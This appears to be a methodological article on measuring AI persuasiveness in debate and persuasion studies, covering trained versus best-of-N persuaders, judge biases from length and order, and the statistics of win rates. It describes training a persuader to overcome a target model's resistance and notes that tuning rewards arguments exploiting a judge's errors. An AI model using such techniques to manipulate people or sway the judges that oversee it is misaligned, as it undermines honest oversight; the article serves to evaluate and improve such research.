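Training takes a lot of compute up front, but afterwards the persuader needs only one draft per reply. Khan and colleagues tried this on a small scale by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by winning human debaters. It became more persuasive but remained less persuasive than Claude 2.0. The model's context window was too small for the full stories, so they trained it on shortened ones.

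*Implicit Beliefs* reports a much larger gain. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to persuade a frozen Qwen3-14B playing characters with hidden reasons to resist. After each turn, they asked a copy of the target three yes/no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before, then discarded the copy so the questions wouldn't affect the conversation. The persuader earned a reward when the probability of "yes" rose, and a further reward based on a judge's rating of its strategy and the target's final decision.

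On 120 new scenarios, the trained persuader won full agreement in 52.5%, compared with 5.0% before training and 25.8% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the persuader. On a subset of 60 scenarios, it also won full agreement from two targets it had never trained against, GPT-5.6 Luna (75%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (45%). No people took part. The study also did not test best-of-N, so it doesn't show how many drafts the untrained persuader would need to match the trained one.

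The number of replies at which training becomes cheaper is easy to calculate once the costs are known. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same calculation for software agents, dividing the one-off cost by the saving each time:

```
break-even replies = cost of training
                     / (cost per reply with selection − cost per reply after training)
```

The successful persuader came from step 60 of its training run. Each step used 64 conversations of at most six turns, so the persuader had written at most 23,040 replies by then. Training also takes compute for the target's replies, the yes/no questions, the judge's ratings and the weight updates. If these bring the total to ten times the compute for the persuader's own replies, training takes as much compute as writing about 230,000 replies. Best-of-16 writes fifteen extra drafts per reply, so its extra drafts would match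 that total after roughly 15,000 replies, or 2,700 conversations of average length. Best-of-4 writes only three extra drafts per reply, so it would reach the same total after about 77,000 replies.

The factor of ten is a guess, and failed attempts can increase the compute needed. The researchers trained three versions that gave different weight to the yes/no questions. The version that looked best during training did worst on new scenarios, so they needed further testing to pick the right one. Three runs of equal length would triple the break-even point to about 46,000 replies. Changing the judge could also require retraining, whereas a best-of-N persuader can just switch scorers.

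An operator who already sends replies chosen by best-of-N can save those replies and train the model to imitate them, so the training examples cost nothing extra. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), one round of this training makes the model at most as good as the original model was with best-of-N. The paper also describes training a model to write drafts that suit best-of-N, which the operator keeps using. As N grows, such a model learns to mix its best replies with more varied ones. That could help a persuader like GPT-4-Turbo, whose drafts seem to have been too similar for selection to make much difference, but the operator would have to pay for both the training and the extra drafts.

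## Measurement errors that inflate or hide the gain

Whether extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much they raise the win rate, which is easy to mismeasure. The judge can favor an argument for its length rather than its quality, which makes the gain look larger than it is. If the judge often picks whichever side comes first, a real improvement can look small.

### Length

Before Khan and colleagues set word limits, debaters that revised their drafts after criticism won more often than those that didn't, but also wrote much longer arguments. The researchers couldn't tell whether quality or length had persuaded the judge.

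The researchers then held a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo argued 291 questions with a target of 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, ratings rose notably with length. The researchers conclude that model judges favour longer arguments even when those arguments are worse. The tournament alone doesn't prove this, because longer arguments have room for more quotations, which are useful evidence for a judge that can't see the story. Testing length alone requires adding words that carry no information, as Zhao and colleagues did with meaningless padding. The padding's success suggests that length alone can sway models from 2025.

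Making more points doesn't help with every recent judge. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* counts the separate points in each legal argument instead of the words. When the small model Qwen3-8B judged with reasoning switched on, the advocate who made more points won 58.8% of the time. With Gemini 3 Pro on a small reasoning budget, that advocate won only 42.6%. Of the twenty judge set-ups, five significantly favoured more points and three significantly favoured fewer. The advocates also differed in other ways (Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.3 points per argument and Gemini 3 Pro 3.5), so these figures may partly reflect which advocate's arguments a judge preferred.

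Khan and colleagues' word limit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since debaters that used criticism still tended to write longer arguments within the limit. Some of the small gain from criticism may therefore come from length. Publishing the average length for each side would let readers check. Recalculating the win rate from only the contests where both sides wrote about the same number of words would be a stricter test.

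The filter that enforces the limit can favour best-of-N. A single-draft debater draws three candidates, and if all three break the limit, it has to send one anyway, truncated and marked as such if it is too long. If half of a model's candidates broke the limit, this would happen to one argument in eight, while a best-of-16 debater, which draws 48 candidates, would almost always have sixteen valid ones. Part of the measured gain from best-of-16 would then come from the opponent's damaged arguments. Drawing new candidates until each debater has enough valid ones would avoid this.

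### Order and labels

A judge that leans towards the side it reads first can distort the win rate in either direction, depending on the design. Suppose that position alone decides 10% of contests, always in favour of the first side. If the best-of-16 persuader always comes first, it will win 55% of the time against an equal opponent. If the judge reads every debate in both orders, neither persuader benefits, but the verdicts that depend on position now split evenly. When such contests make up a share f of the total,

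```
measured win rate = f × ½ + (1 − f) × win rate in the other contests
```

If f is 30% and a persuader wins 80% of the other contests, the measured win rate is 71%. Judging in both orders therefore keeps the bias from creating a false gain, but the bias still makes a real gain look smaller.

Khan and colleagues kept the debaters' names and the letters A and B out of the debaters' prompts, so the arguments never mention them. A program can therefore produce the transcript for the second reading by exchanging the two sides in the finished one. In interactive debates, judges address the debaters by name or letter, so the researchers have to run the whole debate again.

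Among the researchers' judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest position bias, while GPT-4-Turbo's was similar to that of people who had read a transcript. Its confidence was a poor indicator of the bias. In a quarter of cases, it was more than 98% confident even though swapping the positions had reversed its verdict.

The legal study tested newer judges by repeating the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order reversed. The outcome changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the lowest rate among the twenty set-ups, and in 35% with Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral Small was consistently biased against the first party, choosing it only 35% of the time. The published table shows a significant bias in seven set-ups, although the researchers write that there were eight. Two of the seven favoured the first party and five the second.

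A judge can also depend heavily on order without favouring either position overall. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed most of its verdicts when the parties swapped positions, yet it chose the first party 51% of the time. Checking only how often each position won would have missed this problem.

Some verdicts would have changed even without a swap. The legal study compares the reversals with how consistently each judge decided the same case without reading any arguments, and concludes that order has a substantial effect. This is doubtful for some judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92% of the runs without arguments, so two runs could disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15% of the time, which is more than the 11% measured after the swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs could disagree about 6% of the time. The swap reversed 18% of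 its verdicts, so order probably did affect them. A cleaner comparison would repeat the same prompt, including the arguments, without the swap.

*Jagged Judges* found smaller order effects in nine recent models, ranging from 1.9% of verdicts for GPT-5.4 to 6.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Half of its tasks used a five-point scale on which small shifts didn't count. The effect also varied among tasks with only two possible verdicts. It was 0.3% for deciding whether answers to political questions were evasive and 10.8% for deciding whether AI had written a text. Order may matter most when the judge has few other reasons to prefer one verdict. If so, it would distort results most in matches between nearly equal persuaders, such as bo16 against bo8.

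A judge can also ignore cues it should use. With Khan and colleagues' early prompts, the judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones. The researchers showed this by relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified in finished transcripts, which hardly changed the judge's accuracy. After they made the instructions stricter, accuracy fell when they relabelled the correct side's quotations and was high when they relabelled the wrong side's. A scorer that ignored the labels as the early judge did would have given drafts little extra credit for genuine quotations.

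### Several tries counted as one

Cai's simplest persuader succeeded on 96% of questions within eight attempts, but a success rate of about a third per attempt would be enough to produce that figure. Omitting "within eight attempts" makes the persuader look almost three times as effective as it is.

Counting several persuaders together has the same effect. *Jagged Judges* may have done this in its headline figure of 62% to 91% for adaptive persuaders. According to one appendix, a verdict counts as changed if at least one of three persuaders changed it, but another appendix describes the figure as an average over the three. The persuaders' separate rates imply that a single persuader changed about half of the verdicts, while the headline rates average 73%. If the three had succeeded independently, the combined rate would have been about 89%, so they must often have succeeded on the same items.

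Retries also succeed more often when a judge is inconsistent. Suppose that a judge rejects an argument but would accept it in a random 5% of repeats. A persuader that resubmitted it unchanged eight times would win at least once 34% of the time. In practice, a few contested questions may account for most of the inconsistency, in which case the overall effect would be smaller. An experiment on retries could measure this effect by including a control group that resubmits the same argument.

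The scorer's rating of the selected reply can't replace the judge's verdict either. Selecting the highest of many scores inflates the rating. The scorer in Khan and colleagues' tournament also read each draft beside a stock reply, so in a debate between two best-of-16 debaters it could give both sides a probability above 90%, although only one can win.

### Unequal sides and reused questions

When a study compares two prompts, the debaters using them should get the same number of drafts. Otherwise, a worthless new prompt could seem to work very well just because its debater had sixteen drafts and the opponent had one.

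Comparisons between formats can also have this problem. In one of Khan and colleagues' preliminary trials with people, consultants had sixteen drafts, while debaters had four drafts and six criticisms. In the earliest trials, debate transcripts may also have been longer than consultancy transcripts, which could explain why people judged debates more accurately. To rule this out, the researchers gave consultants twice the debaters' word limit, and debate still did better. In the final trial, both consultants and debaters had sixteen drafts.

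Tuning on the test questions inflates results in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good prompts and keeps the one with the highest win rate on those questions. If each win rate has an independent standard error of two percentage points, the chosen prompt will look about three points better than it is, on average. Choosing N or the temperature this way also inflates results.

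Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy on 400 questions that the tournament hadn't used. The tournament ratings were less protected against overfitting, since the prompt comparisons, the length test and the tournament each used 291 questions, apparently the same ones. All the debaters used the tuned prompts, so this probably gave bo16 little advantage over bo1. But it could have favored one model over another, because prompt changes that helped Claude sometimes didn't help the GPT models. The researchers therefore began tuning prompts on both families at once. A new study should put all questions about a given story in the same set, either tuning or test, because they may share their best quotations.

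### How precise is a win rate?

If the 582 debates in a tournament match were independent coin tosses, the standard error of the win rate would be

```
√(0.5 × 0.5 / 582) = 0.021, or about 2 percentage points
```

In the match between two versions of GPT-4-Turbo, bo16 won 50.5% of debates against bo32. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 55%, so the result is evidence of neither a difference nor equality. In Elo terms, the interval runs from a 25-point lead for bo32 to a 32-point lead for bo16. If GPT-4-Turbo's drafts are as similar as its other results suggest, bo32 should lead by only about 10 points, and detecting that lead reliably would take about 9,500 debates.

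Testing more matches for significance also produces more false positives. If all twenty debaters had been equally persuasive, about two of the forty matches would still have shown a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

Debates about the same question aren't independent, so the simple formula can give a standard error that is too large or too small. When one answer is much easier to defend, each persuader tends to win once and lose once, so the overall win rate varies less than it would if each debate were a coin toss. If the side with the correct answer wins 76% of the time, as in the debates between two bo16 copies of GPT-4-Turbo, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points. But a persuader that understands a particular story better might win from both sides. If the same persuader won both debates on every question, the match would contain only 291 independent results, and the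 standard error would be 2.9 points.

Judging every debate in both orders produces 1,164 verdicts, but half of them are second readings of the same arguments, so they add less information than verdicts on new debates would. A standard error of 1.5 points, which treats all the verdicts as independent, is therefore too small.

Resampling by question, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for all these connections. The analyst draws 291 questions at random from the original 291, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. For each draw, the analyst includes all of that question's debates and verdicts. The analyst then calculates the win rate, repeats the procedure at least a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Khan and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples for their Elo ratings but don't state whether they resampled questions,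 debates or matches. Their set has up to five questions per story, so resampling whole stories would be safer still.

Many trials can be misleading if they cover only a few questions. The legal study has 24,000 trials but only fifteen cases. In one setting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the stronger advocate won about 70% of the time in the five American cases, 59% in the five from England and Wales, and 57% in the five Irish ones. The researchers cautiously suggest that models have better knowledge of American law and so respond more to the substance of the arguments. With only five cases per jurisdiction, the choice of cases could explain the difference just as well. If win rates typically varied by 15 points from case to case, a sample of fifteen cases would leave a standard error of about 4 points, however many trials the researchers ran.

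The study's measure of persuadability also has an upward bias. For each pair of advocates, it records how far the more successful one's win rate exceeded 50%, without predicting which one that would be. One of them usually comes out ahead by chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that ignored the arguments would seem to favour the "stronger" advocate about 54% of the time. The lowest average in the study is 58%, so chance may account for part of the excess over 50%. This bias doesn't affect the claim "bo16 beats bo1", which names the expected winner in advance, but it does affect a claim about whichever of twenty debaters came first.

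### A judge at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a judge should give the same verdict every time. In practice, rounding differences in the provider's computations can tip a close choice between two words, and the rest of the answer may then go differently. *Jagged Judges* gives the rate at which verdicts changed over ten identical repeats as 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, with the other models in between. (Models that don't accept a temperature setting ran at their default.)

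The researchers also found that adding 64 random characters to the judge's instructions changed between 2.4% and 11.8% of verdicts, depending on the model. Even a perfectly repeatable judge may therefore reach a different verdict after a meaningless change to its prompt.

More of the uncertainty in a win rate probably comes from the persuaders' drafts and the choice of questions than from the judge. The persuaders write partly at random, so a second run of the same match would produce different arguments, and another set of questions would produce different debates. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 reduces neither source of uncertainty. Resampling by question accounts for both if the persuaders wrote new drafts for each debate.

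### What a rating can hide

Elo ratings can't represent rock-paper-scissors patterns. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of contests, the best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every match, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

Khan and colleagues published the results of individual matches, so readers can look for rock-paper-scissors patterns. With GPT-4-Turbo judging the Claude 2.1 debaters, c2 led bo1 by 31 Elo points and bo4 led c2 by 61, so bo4 should have led bo1 by 92. It led by 70 in their own match. Each of these figures has a standard error of about 15 points, so a discrepancy of 22 is unremarkable. The same check on c2, bo4 and bo16 predicts a lead of 100 points, and the actual lead was 93. A single rating for each debater seems adequate here, since all of them use the same model. Rock-paper-scissors patterns are more likely between models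 with different styles, but few groups of three such debaters all played each other.

The researchers also calculated ratings with TrueSkill, another rating system, and these correlated with their Elo ratings at about 0.99 or higher. This is good evidence that the choice of system made little difference. But TrueSkill, like Elo, gives each player a single strength, so the agreement isn't evidence against rock-paper-scissors patterns.

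The tournament used the Swiss format, in which players with similar scores meet in each round and nobody meets the same opponent twice. Four rounds needed only 40 matches, instead of the 190 required for every pair to meet, but most players can only be compared through their matches against others. GPT-3.5-Turbo is the only model whose bo16 and bo1 versions played each other. For Claude 2.1, the comparison depends on bo4, which beat bo1 by 70 points and lost to bo16 by 39. The total of 109 points predicts a 65% win rate for bo16 over bo1, but its standard error is about 21 points, compared with about 15 for a direct match.

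Chance can also affect the schedule, because pairings depend on points and the winner of a match gets one point whatever the margin. Winning 50.5% of debates therefore counts as much as winning 86.5%. The format is an efficient way to explore many strategies, but a researcher who wants to make a specific claim about two of them should have them play each other.

### Why Khan and colleagues tuned for Elo

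Despite these limits, Elo was a better target for tuning prompts than judge accuracy, even though the researchers' final goal was higher accuracy. Suppose judges are right in 76% of debates, and a new prompt makes the debater with the wrong answer concede one debate in ten. Judges get every conceded debate right, so accuracy rises to 78.4%. But against an opponent with the old prompt, the new debater wins only 21.6% of the time when it has the wrong answer, instead of 24%. Its win rate averaged over both sides falls from 50% to 48.8%. Tuning for Elo would therefore reject the new prompt, although tuning for accuracy would favour it.

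Tuning for accuracy would also miss any improvement that helps both sides equally. Khan and colleagues point out that Elo doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which matters because they want debate to work on questions that have no answer key. But tuning for Elo rewards anything that sways the judge used for tuning, including arguments that exploit its errors, so the result still needs testing with a held-out judge.

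### A template for reporting

A claim such as "bo16 beats bo1" needs enough detail for readers to check for these errors. The table gives the details of the GPT-3.5-Turbo match from December 2023 and lists what a new study should add.

| Item | GPT-3.5-Turbo, bo16 against bo1 | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaders | Same model; temperature 0.8 for bo16 and 0.4 for bo1 | A bo1 debater at 0.8 |
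| Questions | 291, at most five per story | Whether any of them served for tuning |
| Scorer | GPT-4-Turbo | How its prompt differs from the judge's |
| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo, 77.4% for bo16 | How often identical repeats change the verdict |
| Held-out judges | Claude 2.1, 72.8%; GPT-3.5-Turbo, 64.3% | Verdicts from people |
| Submissions per contest | One | For retries, the success rate of the first attempt |
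| Sides | Both, 582 debates | Separate win rates for correct and wrong answers |
| Orders | Both | How often the swap reverses the verdict |
| Length | Target of 100 words, range of 70 to 150 | Average length and truncated arguments for each side |
| Calls per argument | 48 candidates and 16 scores for bo16; 3 candidates for bo1 | Tokens read and written |
| 95% interval | 74% to 81%, if debates are independent | An interval from resampling questions or stories |

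The main result then fits into a short paragraph:

GPT-3.5-Turbo debated a copy of itself on 291 questions, with each side defending both answers, for a total of 582 debates. One copy sent a single draft, and the other sent the best of sixteen as scored by GPT-4-Turbo. When GPT-4-Turbo also judged the debates, the best-of-16 debater won 77.4% of them (95% interval 74% to 81%, treating debates as independent). When the judge was Claude 2.1, which had not scored the drafts, the same debater won 72.8%. Both judges read every debate in both orders, and arguments were limited to 150 words.
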